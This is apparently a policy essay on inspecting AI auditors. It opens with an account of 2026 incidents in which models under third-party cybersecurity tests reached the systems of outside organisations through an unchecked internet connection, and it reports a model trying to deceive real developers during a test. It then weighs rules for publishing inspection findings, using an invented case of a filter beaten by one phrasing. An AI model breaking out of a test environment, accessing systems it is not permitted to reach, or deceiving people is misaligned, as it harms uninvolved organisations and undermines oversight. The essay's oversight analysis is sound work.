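On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of an isolated test and got into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Two days later Anthropic began to review 141,006 of its own test runs and stopped all its cybersecurity tests. It found six runs, the earliest in April, in which three of its models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations. In the most serious case, a model reached a database containing several hundred rows of real data.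 When Anthropic published its account on 30 July, it had managed to contact two of the organisations, and neither had noticed anything.

Other clients then reported similar cases. On 4 August OpenAI said its models had got into a real website with the same name as a fictional target, as Hamit (2026) reports in *Meta AI model hacks outside company during security test*. The next day Meta, which had learned of its case from Irregular, said one of its models had broken into an outside company's service. Irregular confirmed that the Meta case arose from the same problem as Anthropic's. A person familiar with the matter told Griffin and Metz that OpenAI's models had been undergoing the same test as Anthropic's.

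The companies disagreed about who was to blame. Meta attributed its case to "a misconfiguration by Irregular", and OpenAI also blamed a misconfiguration by the firm, according to ITPro's *AI testing firm Irregular the source of ‘misconfigurations’*. Anthropic described a misunderstanding with its partner. It said that neither had known about the open connection, that both could have caught it, and that Anthropic would approach the fixes as if the responsibility were its own. Irregular stressed that no model had escaped from a sealed environment or done anything sophisticated, and said it was writing a paper on good practice.

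Irregular's own account, *Addressing Recent Incidents*, called for an urgent discussion of standards for internet access in tests before release. The cybersecurity news site The Record quoted Zack Korman, who runs a security-focused AI company, as calling the account "full of excuses". Professor Woodward objected to Irregular's statement that it had no evidence of a breach of its customers' systems. He said the statement was probably true but could mislead readers, because it covered Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta and not the outside organisations that the models had broken into.

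Anthropic's account of who was to blame is the most persuasive, partly because it goes against the company's own interest. Irregular ran the environment and should have known whether it was connected to the internet. But Anthropic told the models in its instructions that they were offline, without checking. It also admitted that clearer instructions about which systems were in bounds would probably have prevented the incidents.

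The episode is a good illustration of why an auditor's quality system matters. Someone who examined a single finished test might have seen a sensible exercise with a plausible score. The fault lay in how the testing was set up, and it affected three clients. Anthropic listed the checks that could have prevented the incidents or made them less likely:

- testing every possible route to the internet before starting
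- monitoring the tests as they ran
- reading the records more thoroughly afterwards

An inspector of quality systems would look for procedures like these, much as the FRC checks how an audit firm supervises its teams and finds its own mistakes. A competent inspection in the spring might have caught the problem before Anthropic did. It could also have protected clients that had not yet reviewed their own records. ITPro noted that Irregular's website also listed Google as a customer.

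Public bodies face the risk too. In early August the UK's AI Security Institute reported that Anthropic's Mythos 5 model had tried to deceive real software developers during a test in which the institute had deliberately given models internet access. According to ComplexDiscovery, the institute said that the attempts failed, that it found no resulting harm and that no model escaped. This incident, the Hugging Face breach and Irregular's open connection were three different problems, so ITPro's statement that every incident revealed so far involved Irregular's environment was too broad.

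The new state laws would probably not have applied to Irregular's tests, even if they had been in force. Illinois regulates compliance audits, and California's register covers audits of the controls a developer needs to comply with state law, whereas Irregular was measuring how good models were at hacking. California's voluntary scheme comes closest, since it is meant for organisations that assess the risks of models, and lapses in cybersecurity can count against them. But Irregular would have had to apply for designation, and its clients could have hired it even if it was not designated.

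Anthropic was still planning METR's review a month after its disclosure, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. Anthropic invited METR itself, much as American audit firms chose their own reviewers under the old peer review system. To its credit, Anthropic offered METR much more access than it had to, but the review would presumably not cover Irregular's work for other clients.

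## Which inspection findings about AI auditors should be public?

No regulator routinely inspects the work of AI auditors, so introducing a rule on publishing inspection findings would also mean setting up an inspector. The British and American rules for financial auditors would work badly for auditors with only two or three clients. It would probably be better for inspectors to publicly name an auditor soon after they find a serious fault in its quality system, and to send the findings on each audit to the regulator and the developer's board.

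### Who needs the findings

| User | Decision | What they need from an inspection |
|---|---|---|
| Regulator | Whether to suspend an auditor | Everything, including hazardous details |
| Developer's board | Whether to keep the auditor and trust its last report | The full findings on its own audit, and any faults in the auditor's quality system |
| Managers choosing an auditor | Whom to hire for a particular kind of test | Faults in each candidate's quality system, and evidence of skill in that kind of test |
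| Insurers and business customers | Whether to rely on an audit report when they price cover or buy a model | Whether the auditor's published conclusion still stands |
| The public | How much to believe a developer that says it passed an audit | Plain descriptions of serious faults, with the auditor's name |

*Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) proposes giving regulators and courts an AI auditor's full findings about a developer's system, insurers the parts relevant to the use they are covering, and the public a short statement of the result and its limits. An inspector's findings about the auditor are more awkward to publish, because a single mistake can embarrass both the auditor and the developer whose system it was examining.

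Developers are the least dependable users of these findings, because one that wants an easy pass might seek out an auditor with a poor record. *Outsider Oversight* (Raji et al., 2022), a survey of audit systems in other industries, cites research showing that car owners who can choose their own inspectors choose lenient ones. Insurers, business customers and regulators have more reason to act on a bad result, and they can refuse reports from auditors with known faults.

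Some members of the public have a more direct interest in these findings. In 2026, models under test got into the computer systems of uninvolved organisations. Those organisations would have wanted to know which testers could not contain their tests.

### What researchers have proposed

The most open proposals would require public disclosure of audit results. *Who Audits the Auditors?* (Costanza-Chock, Raji and Buolamwini, 2022), a survey of the field of algorithm auditing, warns that without clear standards, outsiders can't easily verify a company's claim that it has been audited. It recommends a legal duty to disclose the key parts of audit findings so that other experts can review them, as well as formal evaluation of auditors and perhaps accreditation. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) proposes that evaluators who work inside a developer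 publish detailed reports at least every three months.

Review by other experts would be a rough substitute for inspection, because the reviewers would see what the auditor chose to report but not the evidence it overlooked. The underlying problem, as Costanza-Chock described it in an interview for Marketplace's *Algorithms can be biased*, is that auditors hired by companies almost always sign non-disclosure agreements, while the outsiders who publish their findings have the least access.

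A second group wants an inspector like the PCAOB. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes a non-profit "auditor of auditors" whose standards would need government approval. It would accredit auditors, withdraw accreditation, fine auditors for serious violations or refer them for enforcement, and publish analysis of the market. Its inspectors might check an audit by having another auditor repeat it with the same access. The paper's 48 contributors, who do not all endorse every claim, include staff of METR and Apollo Research, which this body would presumably inspect.

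Until a law creates this body, Brundage and colleagues want AI companies, insurers, investors and philanthropists to pay for public assessments of auditors. Assessors would check whether audit reports contain enough detail for others to reproduce the work, and whether different auditors reach similar conclusions from the same evidence. This could start soon, but AI companies would be helping to pay for assessments of their own auditors.

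Kalkar and colleagues also borrow from the PCAOB, but their scheme is closer to accreditation with confidential review. An oversight body would decide which auditors qualify for which kinds of work, then inspect a mix of randomly chosen audits, high-stakes audits and audits that had drawn credible complaints. It would accept each audit, accept it with corrections, or call it materially deficient. Serious or repeated deficiencies would stop an auditor from getting new work while the body reviewed its status. The public would receive anonymous trends in auditors' performance, so an auditor could be barred from new work without outsiders learning why.

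Raji and colleagues take a position somewhere in between. They favour an audit oversight board, and prefer accreditation by a professional body to government licensing, partly because licensing tends to reduce supply and they expect many more people to need audits. They also want a register that summarises audit results, open either to everyone or only to people who pass a vetting process. They call this "restricted transparency" and cite as precedents the American twelve-month rule for audit firms and the US Food and Drug Administration's practice of publishing a summary, without the confidential data, after it decides on a medical device.

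The device summaries protect trade secrets, whereas the twelve-month rule protects a firm's reputation if the firm fixes problems quickly. The rule also covers only criticisms of a firm's quality system, so it is narrower than Raji and colleagues' description suggests. The device precedent is more useful for AI auditors because their files contain many secrets.

Other proposals would add another tester, but someone would still have to check the testers' work. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, has suggested an industry-funded body modelled on Finra, the regulator of American brokerage firms. Its independent experts would review AI models, according to Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026).

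Most of these proposals give far more detail on who should see an auditor's findings on a developer than on who should see an inspector's findings on the auditor. An invented case illustrates the second question.

### One case under four publication rules

Suppose Auditors A, B and C each audit three developers in 2028. A new inspector reads two audit files from each auditor, six of the nine in total. Developers publish redacted audit reports, as Illinois will require, so the public can see which auditor works for which developer.

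Inspectors find a serious fault in Auditor A's audit of Developer Z. The developer had promised a filter to stop its model from helping with cyberattacks, and Auditor A reported that the filter worked. But transcripts in Auditor A's file show that one way of phrasing a request got past the filter. The inspectors also check one other audit by Auditor A, of Developer W, and find it good.

Both of Auditor B's inspected files are good too, but its quality system has a serious fault. Nobody there checks whether the computers it uses for hacking tests can reach the internet. Auditor C has no serious faults.

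| Rule | What outsiders learn about Auditor A's fault | What outsiders learn about Auditor B's fault |
|---|---|---|
| UK rule | One of six named developers had a bad audit | A summary at most, unless the inspector treats Auditor B like one of the FRC's six largest firms |
| US rule | A detailed description without the developer's name | Nothing for at least a year, and nothing ever if Auditor B fixes it in time |
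| Full publication | Everything, including the phrasing that beats the filter | Everything, including how the test computers connect to the internet |
| Mixed rule | A general description at first, then a corrected audit report | The auditor's name and the fault, within weeks and without technical details |

In the UK, the FRC combines results across firms when it inspects few audits at each one. Under that rule, the inspector here would name the six developers whose audits it had read and report that five of the six audits (83%) were good. Readers couldn't tell which developer had the bad audit, so they would suspect Auditor C's clients as much as Auditor A's. Developer Z's board would receive the full findings in confidence.

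If the inspector instead treated the three auditors like the FRC's largest firms, it would publish a result of 50% for Auditor A and 100% for each of the others. It would also describe Auditor B's fault while Auditor B was still fixing it. From Auditor A's result, outsiders would know that the bad audit was either Developer Z's or Developer W's. Developer W would know it was Developer Z's, because its own confidential report shows that its audit was fine. Developer W would therefore learn of a weakness in a competitor's audit that the competitor's customers could not identify.

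Under the US rule, the inspector would issue a report on each auditor. The report on Auditor A would describe the faulty audit without naming the developer or listing the audits inspected, so the developer could be any of Auditor A's three clients. But if the description mentioned a new cyberattack filter, and only one of the three had released a model with one that year, a reader could identify Developer Z. Developer Z's board might be slower to find out, because the PCAOB does not send its findings to the client.

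Auditor B's report would show no defects, because criticism of its quality system would start out confidential. Leading developers release a new model about every two months on average, according to a figure that Kalkar and colleagues cite. At that pace, Auditor B's three clients would release about 18 models in total during its one-year grace period. Auditor B would have a strong incentive to fix the problem quietly, but no duty to warn its clients or the people whose systems its tests might reach.

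**Full publication** would give insurers and customers the most information. Everyone would learn about both faults, and Auditor C and Developer W would get the credit they deserve. But it would also help attackers the most, because the inspector would be publishing instructions for getting past Developer Z's filter that might still work. The file could also contain trade secrets.

Under the **mixed rule**, the inspector would tell the regulator and all three of Auditor B's clients about the fault on the day it confirmed it. It would name Auditor B publicly once the connection was closed, or after 30 days at the latest. The public notice would say that Auditor B had not checked whether its tests could reach the internet, so that other auditors could look for the same mistake. The inspector would send its full findings on Developer Z's audit to the regulator and Developer Z's board. It would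 tell the public only that an auditor had overlooked evidence in its own file.

No one cited above has proposed exactly this rule, but most of its parts are already in practice or have been proposed. The FRC publishes faults in firms' quality systems before the firms have fixed them, and it sends its reports on audits to the audited companies. Brundage and colleagues want boards, and in some cases regulators, to receive full audit reports while the public gets a summary.

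The rule is clearly too lenient on Auditor A. The auditor's other clients don't know that it missed evidence in its own file, and Developer Z's customers are still relying on an incorrect published report. Kalkar and colleagues would make an auditor redo its analysis at its own expense if its conclusions lacked support. Under the mixed rule, Developer Z should then publish the corrected report and note that the earlier one was unreliable. This would identify Auditor A, but only after Developer Z had a chance to repair its filter.

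The inspector should also ask why Auditor A missed the evidence. The fault may be limited to that audit, for example if one employee skipped a page. But if Auditor A never has a second person read the transcripts, its quality system is at fault, and the inspector should publish that finding as quickly as Auditor B's.

### Why a percentage would mean little

With two inspected audits, an auditor's result can only be 0%, 50% or 100%. Auditor A's one good audit out of two is consistent with a true rate of good audits anywhere from about 9% to 91%, and Auditor B's two out of two is consistent with any rate above 34%. An auditor that does good work only half the time has a one-in-four chance of getting 100%. One that does good work nine times out of ten has almost a one-in-five chance of getting 50% or less.

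Waiting for more results would not help much, because at two inspections a year, Auditor A would be testing very different models, probably with different methods and staff, long before there were enough results to judge it.

With only nine files, the inspector could read them all and know how good every audit was that year. But publishing a result for each auditor would reveal even more about individual clients, because a score of three out of three, or none out of three, shows the result of each of that auditor's audits.

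Proficiency tests are a more promising source of numbers. Kalkar and colleagues suggest giving AI evaluators test cases, as forensic laboratories do with their staff, sometimes without telling them which cases are tests. They propose this mainly for certifying individuals, but an inspector could also give each auditor the same 20 invented audit files containing planted faults and publish the scores by name. If Auditor A found 10 of the faults and Auditor C found 18, chance would be unlikely to explain the gap. Because the files are invented, publishing the scores wouldn't reveal any client's secrets.

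Tests with planted faults would measure an auditor's skill but not its independence. An auditor might spot every fault in an invented file and still overlook one in the file of a developer that provides most of its income. Auditors might also learn to prepare for the tests. The scores would be useful alongside inspections of real files but could not replace them.

### The case for secrecy

Auditors may be less candid with inspectors if they expect their answers to be published, and developers may be less candid with auditors if inspectors will see the file. METR's dealings with Anthropic are a partial test of this, because METR has criticised the company in public. In its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, METR said the company had not adequately supported its conclusion that the catastrophic risk from its models automating research was very low.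 METR (2026) published both its original review and an updated one, and explained the differences.

Anthropic continued to work with METR, and in October 2026 it gave six METR employees access broadly comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. This is encouraging, but Anthropic invites such scrutiny, and a more reluctant developer might have reacted differently. METR was also the critic in this case, and nobody knows how frank it would be with inspectors who published criticism of METR.

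As with audit firms, inspectors can help keep people candid by not revealing who described a fault. They should also say publicly when an auditor found the fault itself, as the FRC did with EY. Auditor B would look considerably better if the public notice said that it had found and reported the open connection. A legal duty to answer inspectors' questions would help too, though it can't make anyone volunteer information that inspectors didn't think to ask for.

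The most serious reason to keep findings secret is that they may contain hazardous information. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that some of the information relevant to its safety work could help malicious actors. In the invented case, the phrasing that beat the filter clearly could, but the auditor's mistake, ignoring its own transcripts, would be much less useful to them. Inspectors can usually describe an auditor's mistake without revealing the hazardous details.

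Publishing an auditor's mistake can sometimes help attackers. If they learn that nobody tested Developer Z's filter, they know where to start. The inspector should therefore delay publication briefly to allow time for repairs, with a fixed end date. Security researchers often do something similar when they find a weakness in software, and Brundage and colleagues recommend similar norms for AI.

Commercial secrets need more care, because whoever decides what counts as a secret can also hide embarrassment. Anthropic's arrangements with METR show how much the terms can vary:

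- For a review published on 20 October 2026, Anthropic could veto publication or redact any part. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, stated these terms at the top and said that Anthropic had made no redactions.
- Under the terms announced five days earlier, which did not yet apply to that review, Anthropic has no veto. It can remove only narrow categories of information fixed in advance, and METR can say publicly that the cuts are excessive, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*.
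- A METR report in November on how fast Anthropic is developing AI, which was separate from the new arrangement, contained many redactions. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a post in which co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that they make it "harder for others to check METR's work". He said the missing details were commercially sensitive and could help others to go faster.

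McCandlish's second reason may well be right, but outsiders can't judge it without seeing the details. An inspector should use something like the October terms, except that neither the auditor nor the developer should have the final say over redactions, because both might have something to hide. Either could object, and an arbitrator could settle the dispute, as Brundage and colleagues suggest for audit reports.

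Auditors also worry about lawsuits. Brundage and colleagues note that auditors usually have far less money than developers or insurers, and might turn down the riskiest systems for fear of being sued. A published finding would give an injured person, or an angry developer, useful evidence against the auditor. Brundage and colleagues propose carefully limited legal protection for auditors who act in good faith and follow best practice.

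That protection would address much of the worry, and a careless auditor should not have it anyway. The courts also need to know about careless audits. A 2026 Connecticut law sets up a pilot scheme for verifying AI systems, and Kalkar and colleagues report that verified companies can obtain "evidentiary support" in civil cases. It would be unfair if someone suing such a company could not find out that inspectors had judged the verification worthless. Kalkar and colleagues propose giving courts the full findings, and this could extend to inspectors' findings on the auditor.

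The last argument against publication is that there are too few good AI auditors to risk losing any. Kalkar and colleagues describe the pool as small, with heavy overlap with the staff of the companies that need auditing. Publication could push out an auditor that would have improved, and its clients might have nowhere better to go. When weak audit firms left the American market after 2002, their clients moved to stricter auditors, but that market had plenty of them.

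This is a good argument for a proportionate response. If Auditor B can't run hacking tests safely, it could stop running them and continue to check whether developers follow their own policies. Kalkar and colleagues propose approving auditors for particular kinds of work, which would make this possible. But the argument does not justify hiding the fault, because clients who didn't know about it would go on using Auditor B for the tests it does badly.

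### The case for publicity

Inspectors of AI auditors would probably know the people they inspect. Kalkar and colleagues cite a warning from the Center for Democracy & Technology, an American non-profit, that many evaluators share social circles and ideas about AI risk with frontier developers' staff. Inspectors would need the same rare skills as evaluators and would come from the same circles. They might go easy on former colleagues or miss a mistake that everyone they know would make. Publishing inspection findings would let people outside these circles object.

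Publishing findings is a limited check on inspectors, because the findings contain only what inspectors chose to write. If inspectors overlook a fault or their superiors delete it, outsiders won't see it. The same problem makes the dispute over falling American deficiency rates hard to settle. Changing who sits on the inspection body's board may do more good. Brundage and colleagues want a substantial part of the board to come from outside both AI and auditing, and would let several governments appoint and remove members so that no single government could capture it.

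Another reason to publish findings is that developers in Illinois will choose and pay their auditors. Kalkar and colleagues compare this with credit rating before the 2008 financial crisis, when a bank that did not get the top rating for its securities from one agency could go to another. Raji and colleagues cite a two-year randomised trial in which environmental auditors reported more accurately when they were paid from a common fund rather than by the firms they audited. They also cite a study in which auditors publicly recognised for accuracy tended to be more accurate, particularly when they had conflicts of interest. This suggests that a good public record might partly offset the temptation to please a client.

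Removing the temptation would be more direct. Kalkar and colleagues want developers to pay into a compulsory fund whose administrator would choose auditors partly on their inspection results. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* suggests tying developers' multi-year funding of evaluations to guaranteed access to their models, so that developers could not quietly withdraw the money or the access. Under such systems the administrator would need the inspection results more than the public would. But no American state has set up a fund like this, and publishing faults would be much simpler.

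Auditors also differ in how much they depend on developers. A member of Redwood Research, an AI safety non-profit, wrote in a comment on the forum post *Notes on axes of variation in third party risk assessment* that losing its official relationships with developers would not threaten Redwood's existence. An auditor that earns most of its income from three developers could not say the same. Inspectors should publish how much each auditor depends on its largest client, which would reveal no hazardous information.

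The final argument for publishing findings is that somebody has to check the inspector. Raji and colleagues cite a study in which food safety inspectors who observed the same conditions disagreed 60% of the time about how to apply the health code. Training and peer review made them more accurate and consistent. Copying the PCAOB would not solve the problem of checking the inspector. In Thomson Reuters' *Former PCAOB board member calls for sweeping reforms to audit regulator*, Christina Ho says that the PCAOB's chair is also its chief executive and controls the board's agenda, which makes it hard for the other members to restrain the chair.

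Publishing findings does not by itself let outsiders check them, because the evidence stays in the audit files. A better check would be to have two teams inspect the same files, as the FRC could do to test its grades. With so few audits, this would take little extra work. The teams might agree that Auditor A ignored transcripts but disagree about whether a test was hard enough. The inspector could then see which kinds of finding are reliable enough to publish.

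### Which lessons carry over from financial audits

Inspectors of AI auditors should judge the work rather than the outcome, as the FRC does. They should look at both files and quality systems, because in the invented case the files alone would have made Auditor B look faultless. They should also send their findings directly to someone at the developer who oversees the auditor. Illinois does not require developers to have anything like an audit committee for this purpose, so the law would have to specify who receives the report.

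The headline rate and the practice of hiding a client by leaving out its name do not carry over to AI auditing, because both depend on auditors having many clients. The twelve-month rule is also a poor fit. A firm can probably take a year to fix bad records of its staff's shareholdings without hurting anyone, but a hacking test with an open internet connection can harm outsiders immediately. The FRC's reporting delay would be too long as well, since inspectors would often be reporting on models that developers had already replaced.

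It is uncertain whether clients would punish a criticised AI auditor. The American research found the clearest effects at small audit firms with clients that readers could identify, and AI auditors will resemble those firms more than the Big Four. But a listed company has to answer to its shareholders if its auditor is discredited, whereas several frontier developers are private, and their investors may care more about new models than about who audits them. Pressure would then have to come from regulators, insurers or business customers.

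Financial inspectors can also measure an auditor against detailed standards, which AI auditing mostly lacks. Kalkar and colleagues would separate the criteria that auditors can already check reliably from those that still lack good measurement methods, and add new requirements as the methods improve. The same division would work for publishing inspection findings. At first, inspectors could publish faults that hardly any expert would defend, such as testing the wrong version of a model, accepting a developer's word without evidence or leaving a test connected to the internet. Until there are standards for harder questions, such as whether a test was demanding enough to bring out a model's abilities, inspectors could discuss them privately with the auditor and the regulator.
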